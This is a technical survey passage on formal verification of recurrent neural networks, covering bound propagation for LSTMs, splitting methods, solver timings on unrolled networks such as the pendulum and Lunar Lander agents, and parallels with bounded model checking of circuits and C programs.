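Bound propagation uses one lower and one upper plane at a time. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, let the verifier choose any weighted average of the two lower planes and any weighted average of the two upper ones. An average of two valid bounds is also valid, and the verifier can adjust the weights to improve the final result. Equal weights in the example give

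0.6c − 0.2 ≤ fc ≤ 0.6c + 0.2

which treats the gate as fixed at its midpoint and adds an allowance for the difference. The next forget gate multiplies this allowance along with the rest of the cell state, and the next product adds its own.

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) was the first method to compute guaranteed bounds of this kind for LSTMs. It treats each time step as a layer and works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each operation with its upper plane if the operation's coefficient is positive and its lower plane if the coefficient is negative, repeating this until only the inputs remain. The paper attributes the difficulty of LSTMs to "cross-nonlinearity", the coupling of several gates inside the same state. The method can also restrict the perturbation to a single step, which suits text, where an attacker might change just one word.

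POPQORN finds its planes by a separate numerical optimisation for each operation, which is slow. Ryou and colleagues built a faster verifier, PROVER. It bounds each gate together with the value it multiplies, so the eight operations per unit and step become three curved surfaces: one of the form σ(x)·y and two of the form σ(x)·tanh(y). For a lower bound on one surface, PROVER does the following:

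1. It samples 100 points and uses a linear program to find the plane that stays below the surface at all of them and as close to it as possible.
2. The plane may still rise above the surface between the samples. PROVER calculates the largest overshoot and lowers the plane by that amount. Calculus narrows the search to the corners of the range and the points where a derivative is zero.
3. It repeats the sampling in four triangular parts of the range, which gives up to five different planes, all valid over the whole range.
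4. It adjusts the weights of their average by gradient descent, so as to improve the bound on the final output.

Ryou and colleagues illustrate the last step with a single LSTM step that has two units and one input between −1.2 and 1.2. The property is that the second output exceeds the first. Using the closest plane for every operation gives a lower bound of −0.11 on the difference between the outputs, which is too low to prove the property, but adjusting the weights raises the bound to 0.01, which is enough. Calculating the outputs directly puts the smallest difference at about 0.10, so even the improved bound loses most of the margin.

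One comparison of POPQORN and PROVER used an LSTM with 32 units that reads an image of a handwritten digit in seven slices. When only the first slice could change, POPQORN took an average of 2,160 seconds per image, while PROVER took 65 seconds with one plane per operation and 348 with adjusted weights. Both versions of PROVER also proved robustness to larger changes than POPQORN did. All three methods did worst on changes to the early slices, because the approximation error then passes through every later step.

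Another experiment changed all slices at once, by up to 0.01 per pixel, on 100 correctly classified images. The table gives the percentage of these images proved robust.

| Steps | Units per layer | Layers | One plane | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89 | 91 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92 | 93 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73 | 92 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65 | 95 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56 | 63 |

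These results seem to depend on how many operations the error passes through in sequence, rather than on the total number of operations. The single-layer network with 128 units has 4,096 nonlinear operations over its four steps, more than twice as many as the seven-step network, yet PROVER proved 95% of its images and only 63% for seven steps. The results with one plane also fit this explanation, falling from 89% to 65% as layers are stacked. Adjusting the weights made up for the extra layers but recovered little of the loss from the extra steps. The networks were trained separately, so some of the difference may come from training.

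PROVER was also the first verifier to handle realistic LSTM speech classifiers. For a network that recognises 35 spoken words, it proved 75% of the tested recordings robust to noise 110 decibels quieter than the signal, and 46% robust to noise 100 decibels quieter.

### Splitting curved operations

Branch and bound splits a ReLU's input range at zero, which gives each part an exact linear encoding. Splitting a sigmoid's range leaves both parts approximate, so the verifier needs a rule for where to split and may have to split the same range again.

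Shi and colleagues' method, GenBaB, computes split points before running any queries. For each kind of operation and each possible range, it searches for the split point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines. It stores the results in a table and uses the midpoint where the table has no valid entry. Building the table for an LSTM took 761 seconds, but the same table can be used for every query about that network.

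GenBaB can split either input to the product of the forget gate and the cell state. In the example above, splitting c at 0 cuts the largest error in each part from 0.2 to 0.1. The cell state c_t also enters the tanh that produces h_t, so splitting its range tightens both operations. GenBaB therefore chooses which value to split, rather than which operation, and adds up the areas for all the operations that each value enters. Shi and colleagues illustrate splitting a cell state at 0.86 in an LSTM.

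GenBaB chooses which value to split by estimating how much each split would raise the final bound. Recomputing all the bounds for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB updates only the operations that use the value directly, then uses linear bounds saved from the first pass to skip the intermediate steps back to the inputs.

They tested it on the seven-step LSTM from PROVER's evaluation, which has the 1,792 operations counted earlier, and on two four-step LSTMs that classify small colour photographs. Each query had a 300-second limit. The table shows how many of 100 images each method proved robust. The last column counts the images for which an attack algorithm found no counterexample, so it is an upper limit on how many images any sound verifier could prove robust.

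| Network | PROVER | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| Photographs, 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| Photographs, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

Most of the improvement over PROVER on the digits comes from better bounds, which added 19 proofs before any splitting. Splitting added two more. On the photographs, splitting added four proofs in one case and five in the other. Shi and colleagues had made the photograph tests deliberately hard by removing every image that basic bound propagation could already prove. With the same selection, splitting helped far more on small vision transformers, which process an image without recurrence. For one of them, it raised the number of proofs from 1 to 49.

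In principle, splitting can prove any LSTM property that holds with some margin, because dividing the input range into small enough boxes makes the enclosures of all the operations as tight as necessary. However, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of input values, and each additional time step adds more input values.

Lin and Hong also extended their method, which splits a few influential neurons, to LSTMs. They split the sigmoid and tanh gates at points chosen by the same area measure. They tested this on small networks that classify handwritten digits. The table shows how many of the failed proofs among the first 50 images succeeded after splitting.

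| Steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

With 8 units, splitting recovered 38 of 49 failed proofs at two steps and 15 of 50 at seven. Across all four network sizes, the share of failed proofs recovered fell from 64% at two steps to 21% at seven. Recoveries peaked at two steps for the three larger sizes, but at four for the 4-unit network. Lin and Hong attribute the overall decline to the fixed splitting budget, as they do for plain RNNs. Each LSTM step adds four gate approximations per unit, counting the candidate, so an 8-unit LSTM has 64 gate values to approximate over two steps and 224 over seven.

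### GRUs, state-space models and the missing benchmarks

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM with two gates and no separate cell state:

n_t = tanh(W x_t + b + r_t · (U h_(t−1) + d))

h_t = n_t + z_t · (h_(t−1) − n_t)

The gates r_t and z_t are sigmoids of the input and the old state, and b and d are constant vectors. In this form, a unit needs two sigmoids, one tanh and two products per step, or 1,120 operations for seven steps of 32 units. Like the LSTM, and for the same reasons, the GRU has no exact MILP form. Ko and colleagues derive bounds for both. Ryou and colleagues test PROVER only on LSTMs but expect it to extend easily to GRUs. Both GRU products do have the form σ(x)·y, which PROVER already handles. Lin and Hong leave GRUs to future work.

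State-space models differ more, because in their basic form the recurrence is linear:

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

Unrolling a linear state-space model adds only linear equations, with no binary variables at any sequence length. If the layers between the recurrences use ReLUs, the whole query has an exact MILP form. Many newer state-space models, such as Mamba, let the input determine how much of the state to keep, which reintroduces a product of two variables at every step, much like the LSTM's forget gate.

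Verifiers have had little shared testing on any of these cells. Kaulen and colleagues list the architectures of all 25 scored benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2025, and none is recurrent. The 2026 overview by Ladner and colleagues also includes no recurrent network, but it covers only 25 of the 30 scored benchmarks, omitting five newer ones that include a cruise-control task and a multimodal task. Even a benchmark for predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts from sequences of sensor readings uses convolutional networks that read a whole time window at once. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT still listed recurrent networks as supported.

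The competition's file format may have been part of the obstacle, because its first version could not express a property that applies the same network more than once. The version introduced in 2026 allows several networks in one query, so a benchmark author should be able to declare one copy of a cell per time step and connect the copies directly.

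## Measured solver times on unrolled networks

The shared competitions have not tested recurrent networks, so published solver times for unrolled RNNs come from a handful of papers. Each paper uses its own networks, properties and computer, which makes their times hard to compare. The more useful figure is how fast solver time grows with the number of steps within one study.

### The pendulum agent

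Akintunde and colleagues timed RNSVerify on their pendulum agent, an RNN with 16 hidden ReLU units that pushes the pendulum left or right with a torque of −1 or 1. The pendulum starts between upright and π/64 to the right, with a rightward velocity between 0 and 0.3. The property is that the angle is above −ε after n steps, so the pendulum leans less than ε to the left. They tested four values of ε and every n from 1 to 8, using both the input-on-start and input-on-demand unrollings. They ran Gurobi 7.5.2 on an Intel Core i5-3320M laptop processor with 4 GB of memory. They mention no time limit, and the longest run took less than 12 minutes.

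These times are hard to interpret unless you know which properties are true, because the solver has to rule out every possible run to prove a true property but can stop at the first counterexample to a false one.

Half of the answers follow from the pendulum's equations, without a solver. As long as the pendulum is less than a quarter turn from upright, a smaller angle, velocity or torque leads to a smaller angle and velocity at the next step. The lowest possible angle therefore comes from starting upright and at rest and pushing left at every step. If that angle is above −ε, the property holds for any agent with these two actions. The table marks these cases with an asterisk and gives solving times in seconds, first for input on start and then for input on demand.

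| Steps | Lowest possible angle | ε = π/10 (0.314) | ε = π/30 (0.105) | ε = π/50 (0.063) | ε = π/70 (0.045) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.008 | 0.056 / 0.004* | 0.067 / 0.012* | 0.011 / 0.011* | 0.014 / 0.014* |
| 2 | −0.023 | 0.052 / 0.060* | 0.179 / 0.114* | 0.138 / 0.244* | 0.197 / 0.253* |
| 3 | −0.046 | 0.372 / 0.247* | 0.904 / 1.068* | 5.794 / 6.092* | 0.552 / 0.125 |
| 4 | −0.079 | 2.578 / 2.176* | 7.222 / 5.359* | 0.378 / 0.182 | 0.368 / 0.198 |
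| 5 | −0.123 | 20.57 / 10.04* | 31.07 / 0.293 | 0.748 / 0.317 | 0.663 / 0.294 |
| 6 | −0.178 | 73.97 / 13.99* | 3.264 / 0.367 | 31.07 / 0.357 | 23.99 / 0.359 |
| 7 | −0.248 | 54.30 / 31.93* | 96.54 / 0.497 | 116.8 / 0.488 | 207.8 / 0.478 |
| 8 | −0.334 | 693.2 / 0.689 | 294.9 / 0.660 | 239.8 / 0.696 | 243.3 / 0.703 |

The other 16 properties are false if the agent keeps pushing left, as it does in the three-step counterexample described earlier. The input-on-demand times suggest that it keeps pushing left, since every query without an asterisk took less than 0.71 seconds, even at eight steps, while the proofs took up to 32 seconds.

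In the first column, the only one in which the property stays true beyond four steps, the input-on-demand time rises from 0.06 seconds at two steps to 32 seconds at seven, a factor of about 3.5 per step. With input on start, the factor is about 4. Akintunde and colleagues write that their tool "scales well with the number of steps". With input on demand, eight steps look easier than four, but only because the eight-step properties are apparently all false.

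They also write that input on demand performs better "in all cases", but in their table it is faster in 25 of the 32 cases, equally fast in two and slower in five, by at most 0.3 seconds. All seven exceptions are at three steps or fewer.

The faster version is between 1.2 and 5.3 times as fast as the slower one for the proofs from four steps onwards, and roughly 340 to 1,000 times as fast for the apparent counterexamples at eight steps. Akintunde and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to the size of the constraint problem, but at eight steps the slower version has only 2.2 times as many variables. Some of the gap at eight steps may be luck, because a solver can find a counterexample early or late depending on which cases it tries first. The table gives one time per query, with no repeated runs to show how much the times vary.

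All the properties marked with an asterisk hold for any agent whose torque is at least −1, so proving them does not require knowing the RNN's weights. Gurobi is not given this fact and may still split cases on the agent's neurons. But the experiment does not show how long it takes to prove a property that holds only because of the network's learned weights.

### Speaker recognition over 180 steps

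Jacoby and colleagues compared RNSVerify with their own tool, RnnVerify, on a small speaker-recognition network. They trained this network for the comparison, with a single hidden layer, because of technical constraints in RNSVerify. Each query repeated one of 25 random 40-number inputs at every step, then allowed a perturbation of up to 0.01. The queries covered 2 to 20 steps. Both tools proved every query, but RNSVerify's average time rose much more steeply as the sequences grew longer. In a separate test with 180 steps, RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours, while RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds. Jacoby and colleagues do not say in their evaluation which computer they used.

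RnnVerify is much less sensitive to sequence length because it checks an invariant on a single copy of the cell. The invariant bounds each value in the old hidden state by a linear formula such as α(t − 1). For a single hidden neuron, the tool finds α by binary search, raising it if the bound does not stay true and lowering it if the bound is true but too weak to prove the property. In the running example, the bound stays true if α is at least 3, and it proves that the output stays below 16 for five steps if α is below 3.25, so any value in that range works. With several neurons in a layer, changing one bound can invalidate another, so the tool chooses all the bounds together by solving a MILP. This MILP contains constraints for every time step, but only for one layer, and Jacoby and colleagues found that it was never the bottleneck.

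In the main experiment, 931 of 2,850 queries stayed undecided. Its six larger networks had about 220 neurons each, with one or two recurrent layers of 2, 4 or 8 units followed by five ordinary layers of 32. RnnVerify took a median of 5.39 seconds per query and a maximum of 5,701 seconds, and it generally proved fewer queries for longer sequences. The linear limits it places on neuron values keep widening with t, whereas the actual values usually do not grow much.

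The 24-hour timeout is also weaker evidence against unrolling than it seems, because RNSVerify uses the explicit layout. With input on demand, even a single explicit network for 180 steps has to copy inputs from one layer to the next 16,110 times. At 40 numbers per input, that is about 644,000 values that a recursive encoding avoids. Hosseini and Lomuscio introduced the recursive encoding three years later, and no one seems to have tried it on this network.

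It might also settle some of the 931 undecided queries. These concern only the last output, so the unrolled network needs just one copy of the five ordinary layers. At 20 steps, the largest network would then have 480 ReLUs, 320 in the recurrent layers and 160 in the ordinary ones. A MILP solver finished the ten-step Lunar Lander queries described below, which have more ReLUs. The networks and properties are different, so this doesn't guarantee success, but the queries are not obviously too large.

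In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) instead compute the set of hidden states that the network can reach and pass it from step to step. Each set is a "star set", defined by a centre point, a list of directions and linear constraints on how far the set extends along them. They report that their exact method is 10 times as fast as earlier methods and their over-approximating one 100 to 5,000 times as fast. The factor of 10 is the relevant one for comparison with unrolling, because the over-approximating method can also leave queries undecided.

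### Lunar Lander with three methods

The most informative timings come from Hosseini and colleagues, who ran three methods on the same network and computer. The network has two recurrent layers of 32 units and controls a simulated spacecraft in Lunar Lander, a standard test environment for reinforcement learning. At each step it takes as input the craft's position, its angle and whether each leg touches the ground, then fires the main engine or one of two side engines, or does nothing. Wind makes the environment non-deterministic. The property to verify is that after t steps the craft is tilted by less than ε, where ε is π/30, π/20 or π/10.

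All three methods used Gurobi on a workstation with a 16-core AMD processor and 256 GB of memory, with a limit of 10,000 seconds. The first was RNSVerify's explicit unrolling, and the second was the recursive encoding. The third added bound propagation and adaptive splitting, which, before the MILP solver starts, remove ReLUs that are certainly active or inactive. The table gives the range of times in seconds over the three values of ε.

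| Steps | Explicit unrolling | Recursive encoding | Recursive with bounds and splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 5.8–6.7 | 0.1 or less |
| 2 | 195–211 | 13–20 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–14.5 |
| 4 | 1,725–1,829 | 49–60 | 33–39 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | Over 10,000 | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 7 | Over 10,000 | 148–186 | 99–108 |
| 8 | Over 10,000 | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 9 | Over 10,000 | 767–947 | 235–476 |
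| 10 | Over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

With explicit unrolling, each additional step multiplies solver time by 4.3 to 4.4 on average. The factor is 1.8 to 1.9 with the recursive encoding. Bounds and splitting lower it to 1.5 to 1.6, measured from five steps to ten.

At five steps, the recursive encoding is about 100 times as fast as explicit unrolling, but removing repeated constraints explains only part of this speedup. Explicit unrolling already takes 3.3 to 4.1 times as long at one step, where there is nothing to repeat and no input to hold, so that gap must come from other differences between the implementations. If the gap stays the same at five steps, repetition accounts for the remaining factor of 24 to 30. At five steps, the explicit version contains 15 copies of the network's recurrent layers and 20 held inputs, while the recursive version contains five copies and no held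 inputs.

The remaining time is spent on the search itself. From five steps to ten, the recursive constraint problem roughly doubles in size, but the solving time rises 18-fold to 28-fold. Each step adds 64 ReLUs for the agent alone, which could in theory multiply the number of cases by 2^64. In practice, each step slightly less than doubles the solving time, as if it added slightly less than one neuron that the solver has to split in every case.

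Bound propagation alone proves all the properties for one and two steps, in a tenth of a second or less. From four steps onwards, every query needs the MILP solver. The speedup over the plain recursive encoding is about 1.5 times at five steps and 3.5 to 4 times at ten. Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain at longer horizons as around an order of magnitude, which is more than their table shows.

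One entry in the table cannot be right as printed. At three steps, the table shows bound propagation alone proving the strictest limit, π/30, in 0.2 seconds, while the looser limits needed the MILP solver and about 14 seconds. Bounds that prove the tilt stays below π/30 also prove it stays below π/10, so the table may have two values swapped.

Whether a property is true or false should affect the solving time less here than in the pendulum study, because the printed algorithm maximises the tilt before comparing it with ε, so the solver can't stop early at a counterexample. If the tool works this way, all three values of ε give the same optimisation problem. The difference between 1,392 and 2,241 seconds at ten steps would then be variation between runs of the same problem, and a single time could easily be off by half.

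If the growth continued at the same rates, the plain recursive encoding would reach the 10,000-second limit after 12 or 13 steps and the full method after 16 to 18. Because the time would grow exponentially, a computer ten times as fast would add only about five steps. Even if the time grew by a factor of 1.5 per step, solving a query with 50 steps, the horizon of the cruise-control task, would take more than a century. These are crude projections from one network.

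Hosseini and colleagues ran the two older methods themselves, using their own code for the recursive encoding. Researchers have less reason to tune competing methods well, but this is less of a concern than usual here because Alessio Lomuscio co-authored all three methods. Running the methods on one computer makes their times much easier to compare, since the pendulum study used a laptop and a much older version of Gurobi. Despite those differences, solver time for explicit unrolling grew at similar rates in the two studies, by 3.5 to 4 times per step for the pendulum and 4.3 to 4.4 times for the lander.

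### Several agents at once

The same paper also uses Simple Spread, an environment in which two or four agents try to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent can start anywhere in a square. Each has two recurrent layers of 8 units, so four agents together have 64 recurrent units per step, as many as the lunar lander.

Hosseini and colleagues check two properties of the first agent for values of t from 0 to 9. The first is that the agent reaches a landmark within t steps and then stays at one for t steps. The second is that at every point in the first t steps, the agent will be at a landmark again within another t steps. Both can involve states up to 2t steps ahead, or up to 18 steps when t = 9. They report that solving time grows "almost exponentially" with t. Every query needed the MILP solver because bound propagation alone was never enough.

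These runs show that the method can handle several recurrent agents in one query and horizons beyond ten steps. However, Hosseini and colleagues report that the property about staying at a landmark holds and the other one fails. This is impossible, because any run that satisfies the first property also satisfies the second. If an agent stays at a landmark for t steps, then from any point in the first t steps it is at a landmark again within t steps. They may have swapped the names of the two formulas, which would not affect the times.

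### Exact reachable sets

Zhang and Xu give no running times for their hybrid-zonotope method, which computes every state a system can reach, so its speed cannot be compared with that of the other methods. They tested it on two carts connected by springs and dampers, using a 4-unit RNN to imitate the carts and an 8-unit RNN to imitate their controller. They computed the exact reachable sets up to step 5 from a box of starting positions and velocities, on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i5-11400F processor and 32 GB of memory.

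It does report the number of unstable neurons at each horizon, which the timed RNN studies leave out. The exact sets for steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 involve totals of 3, 5, 6 and 9 unstable ReLUs, respectively. Each unstable ReLU adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations to the description of the set. The two RNNs together have 12 hidden units, so the four applications of the system from step 1 to step 5 involve 48 hidden ReLUs. The nine unstable ones allow at most 512 combinations, which a MILP solver can handle easily.

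The increases from one step to the next are 2, 1 and 3, which is no clear sign that instability spreads faster at later steps. This may be because the controller is designed to bring the carts to rest, which tends to shrink differences between runs. Four horizons for one small system are too few to tell how larger RNNs behave.

An exact set can answer several queries. To check safety up to step T, a verifier tests whether each of the T − 1 later sets overlaps the unsafe region, which takes one MILP per set. Zhang and Xu also run the analysis backwards from a small unsafe region to find every starting state in the box that leads to it at step 5. This gives all the violating runs instead of one counterexample. When they lower their limit on binary variables from nine to two, the sets for the carts become larger but still contain every reachable state.

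### Fifty steps with feed-forward controllers

Verifiers have handled much longer horizons when the controller has no memory. *Closing the Loop* compares its branch-and-bound tool, CLIPPER, with OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, two older tools that use MILP, on tasks from the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition. All three tools ran on the same workstation, with a 16-core AMD processor, 64 GB of memory and an Nvidia RTX 3060 graphics card. The MILP tools used Gurobi 13.0.2 with no time limit. The table gives the times in seconds for the four tasks that all three tools support.

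| Task | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 0.5 | 12 | 111 |
| Cart with a rotating actuator | 20 | 0.7 | 562 | 984 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 50 | 79 | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Single pendulum | 20 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The pendulum's property is false, so its times are for computing the reachable sets instead of proving the property.

The number of copied neurons seems to be a poor guide to solving time across different systems. The cruise controller has 100 ReLUs, so unrolling it for 50 steps gives 5,000, yet OvertPoly took 12 seconds. The ten-step Lunar Lander query has 640 agent ReLUs, and the plain recursive encoding took at least 1,392 seconds.

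The unicycle task suggests one reason. Its controller has 500 ReLUs, but the first pass of bound propagation found only seven unstable neurons. The starting ranges are narrow, at most 0.05 wide in every coordinate, so most neurons never switch. Across all the competition tasks, CLIPPER split the ranges of state variables such as position and speed, and never split neurons, because most of the error came from approximating the equations of motion.

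CLIPPER's speed does not carry over directly to recurrent controllers. CLIPPER normally keeps a box of possible states at each step and discards the relations between variables and between steps. If the box is too wide to prove the property, it computes linear bounds that keep those relations. This works well when the state has four or six numbers. In a system with the lunar lander's controller, the state would also include 64 hidden values, and boxes around those are prone to the wrapping effect.

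CLIPPER is also incomplete. It reached no conclusion on the quadrotor and spacecraft docking tasks, two of the competition's 12. CORA, which represents sets of states with more flexible shapes than boxes, took only 13 seconds on the unicycle task.

The baselines in this comparison received more care than those in the RNN studies. The authors checked every setting they had chosen for the rival tools against those tools' competition scripts. They found that they had run CORA with general defaults, which made its computed sets look larger than they should, so they repeated those runs. CLIPPER's three authors also helped develop OvertPoly, so they knew that baseline well.

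Results from the MILP tools also suggest that solving time can depend heavily on how a network was trained. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), the paper on OvertPoly, includes new controllers trained for the unicycle and the cart with the rotating actuator. These took far less time to verify than the competition's networks, even though the architecture differed only in the number of neurons per layer. The paper suggests that the new networks were "better conditioned". The Lunar Lander study used only one trained network. Its growth factors are reliable for comparing the three methods on that network, but another RNN of the same size could have much higher or lower ones.

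## What bounded model checking of hardware and software shows

Engineers were unrolling circuits and programs for verification long before anyone did the same to neural networks. In bounded model checking (BMC), a tool writes out k copies of a system's transition rule as one formula and uses a solver to search for a run that violates a given property within k steps. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced the method for hardware, and *A Tool for Checking ANSI-C Programs* (Clarke, Kroening and Lerda, 2004) presented CBMC, which applies it to C code. An unrolled RNN query has almost the same form, so BMC's record is useful evidence of how deep such searches can go and when they amount to a proof.

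### The formula and its counterpart

For a property that must hold at every step, the BMC formula is

I(s_0) and T(s_0, s_1) and … and T(s_(k−1), s_k) and (B(s_0) or … or B(s_k))

I describes the initial states, T the allowed transitions and B the bad states. For a circuit, each s_i is a list of bits, and a SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula.

The survey *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) gives an example with two processes that share a resource. Each process has a bit that is 1 while it uses the resource. Both bits start at 0, and the bad state is 11. The correct rules let only one process use the resource at a time, but a faulty transition leads from 10 to 11. The formula is unsatisfiable for the bound k = 1, but the solver finds the run 00, 10, 11 when k = 2.

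| Part of the BMC formula | In a circuit | In an unrolled RNN |
|---|---|---|
| I(s_0) | Bits at power-on | h_0 = 0 |
| T(s_i, s_(i+1)) | Logic that computes the next bits | The cell, with a new input variable and its limits |
| B(s_0) or … or B(s_k) | A bad state at some clock cycle | A bad output at some time step |
| k | Number of clock cycles | Horizon T |
| Satisfying values | A run into a bad state | An input sequence that violates the property |

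The formula is a recursive encoding. For more general properties over time, the 1999 translation grows with the square of k. The 2003 survey's version grows linearly because it gives every repeated subformula its own variable.

A SAT solver handles only true-or-false variables, while an RNN needs real numbers. Solvers that handle both are older than neural network verification. The 2003 survey mentions an extension of BMC to systems with clocks, which used a SAT solver that also accepts linear constraints over real variables. Such a solver can also handle a ReLU query.

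### Unwinding a C loop

The following loop computes the running example for whole-number inputs between −3 and 3.

```
h = 0; t = 0;
while (t < n) {
    h = h + x[t];
    if (h < 0) h = 0;
    t = t + 1;
}
assert(h < 16);
```

Suppose n is 5 and the user asks CBMC for five copies of the loop body. CBMC replaces the loop with these copies, each inside an `if (t < n)` in case the loop stops early. After the last copy, it adds `assert(!(t < n))` to check that no iterations remain. Clarke and colleagues call this the unwinding assertion.

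CBMC then renames the variables so that the program assigns each one only once. With the conditions that are always true left out, the result is

```
a1 = h0 + x0;   h1 = (a1 < 0) ? 0 : a1;
a2 = h1 + x1;   h2 = (a2 < 0) ? 0 : a2;
a3 = h2 + x2;   h3 = (a3 < 0) ? 0 : a3;
a4 = h3 + x3;   h4 = (a4 < 0) ? 0 : a4;
a5 = h4 + x4;   h5 = (a5 < 0) ? 0 : a5;
```

These are the equations of the unrolled RNN, with one state variable per step. CBMC joins them into a formula C and takes the assertion h5 < 16 as the property P. It then translates every number into bits and gives "C and not P" to a SAT solver. No solution exists, as with real-valued inputs.

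Suppose n can instead be any number from 1 to 8, still with five copies. Without the unwinding assertion, CBMC would report that h stays below 16, although six inputs of 3 give h = 18. With the assertion, the check fails for n = 6 and CBMC suggests a larger bound. Eight copies satisfy the assertion, and the solver then finds the real violation of h < 16.

A classifier that always reads the same number of inputs does not need an unwinding assertion, because the assertion would be trivially true. The `if` around each copy can still be useful when a classifier accepts recordings of varying length, up to T steps. T guarded copies then cover every length in one query, because copies beyond the end of the recording leave the state unchanged. In a MILP this takes about one extra 0-or-1 variable per step. If an RNN generates text until it produces an end marker, its own outputs determine when it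 stops, so a bounded proof about its complete outputs does need an unwinding assertion.

The unwinding assertion can also be impossible to satisfy in practice. Gadelha and colleagues, in *Handling Loops in Bounded Model Checking of C Programs via k-Induction*, give a loop that counts an arbitrary unsigned integer x down to 0, followed by an assertion that x equals 0, which is plainly true. But if x has 32 bits, unwinding the loop completely takes 4,294,967,295 copies of its body, and with fewer the tool reports a failure.

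### What the method achieved

Earlier model checkers stored the set of all reachable states as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that represents a true-or-false function. BDDs can be compact, but for many circuits they outgrow the computer's memory. BMC doesn't need to store this set because it searches only for a single run.

The 1999 paper compares the two approaches on a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers step by step. Each checker had to show that the circuit's 16 output bits match those of a multiplier without memory. A BDD-based checker took 25 seconds for the lowest bit and 1,741 seconds for the eighth, and ran out of memory at 1 GB on the ninth. BMC with the SAT solver PROVE checked all 16 bits in 1,066 seconds, using at most 5 MB. The BMC results are full proofs because each bit has its final value after a known number of steps.

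Another test checked whether a circuit that gives up to 15 users exclusive access to a shared resource eventually grants every request. When Biere and colleagues weakened the assumptions so that this property became false, BMC found a counterexample within a second for 15 users, while the BDD checker took 1,429 seconds. For the correct circuit, they had no limit on how long a counterexample might be, so they could only show that none existed at particular lengths. With PROVE, this took 27 seconds for length 5 and 1,992 seconds for length 10, a 74-fold increase. Similarly, the computation needed to verify true properties of unrolled RNNs grows quickly with the horizon.

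Companies soon tested BMC on their own designs, and the 2003 survey collects the results. On 17 circuits from Intel, the BDD tool finished 10 and the SAT-based tool finished 14. The three circuits the SAT-based tool could not finish were the deepest, at 40, 41 and 60 steps. Compaq searched for bugs in the memory system of its Alpha processor, with these times in seconds.

| Steps to the bug | BDD | BMC |
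|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62,280 | 85 |
| 26 | 32,940 | 19 |
| 34 | 11,290 | 586 |
| 38 | 18,600 | 39 |
| 53 | 54,360 | 1,995 |
| 56 | 44,640 | 2,337 |
| 76 | 27,130 | 619 |
| 144 | 44,550 | 10,820 |

BMC was about 730 times as fast at 25 steps but only four times as fast at 144. By the survey's estimate, BMC usually could not find bugs deeper than about 80 steps in reasonable time, so the Alpha result is an exception.

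Better solvers extended these limits without any change to the encoding. On 13 IBM designs with known bugs, at depths from 5 to 38, the standard form of the SAT solver GRASP failed on five. Chaff, released in 2001, solved all 13, each in at most 381 seconds. Growth rates measured on unrolled RNNs likewise depend on both the solver and the problem.

But the 80 steps are not a forecast for RNNs. Transitions between bits have no numeric bounds that could widen from step to step, and most of these industrial queries had a bug to find, which let the solver stop early, as in the pendulum study by Akintunde and colleagues.

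This is largely why BMC became known for finding bugs. The tool starts with a small k and raises it, so the first counterexample is as short as possible and easier to understand. An RNN verifier that raises T in the same way gets the same benefit. For a threshold of 10 in the running example, it would find nothing up to three steps and then return a four-step sequence. But if the property is true, each k only rules out violations up to k, and the search has no natural stopping point. Frade explains in the lecture slides *CBMC* that this software tool proves assertions under a given bound but in general cannot prove programs with unbounded loops correct.

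### When a bounded search is enough

The search can end for a finite circuit, because a circuit with n bits of state has at most 2^n states and cannot reach any new ones beyond some depth. The 2003 survey calls a depth a completeness threshold if the absence of violations up to that depth proves the property for runs of every length. For a property that must hold at every step, it is enough to search to the depth by which every reachable state can be reached.

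That depth can be very large. A 32-bit counter has few gates, but it takes more than four billion steps to count from 0 to its last value. The depth is also hard to calculate, because doing so means comparing every long run with all shorter ones. SAT solvers can check a simpler quantity, the length of the longest run that never repeats a state. This length is at least as large as the depth needed, but it may be much larger. For example, if every state leads directly to every other, one step reaches them all, but a run can visit every state once before repeating any.

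The simpler quantity sometimes works well. The 1999 paper verifies a circuit that rotates the contents of a set of registers, and shows that no run can take more steps than there are registers without repeating a state. With ten registers, PROVE established this limit in about a second and needed another 55 seconds to prove the property. The BDD checker ran out of memory at seven registers.

Real-valued hidden states have no such limit in general. In the running example, an input of 3 at every step raises the state to 3, 6, 9 and so on, so each step reaches new values. Keeping the state within a bounded range does not guarantee a limit either. If the recurrent weight is 1/2, the largest state after t steps is 6(1 − 2^(−t)), which stays below 6 but rises at every step.

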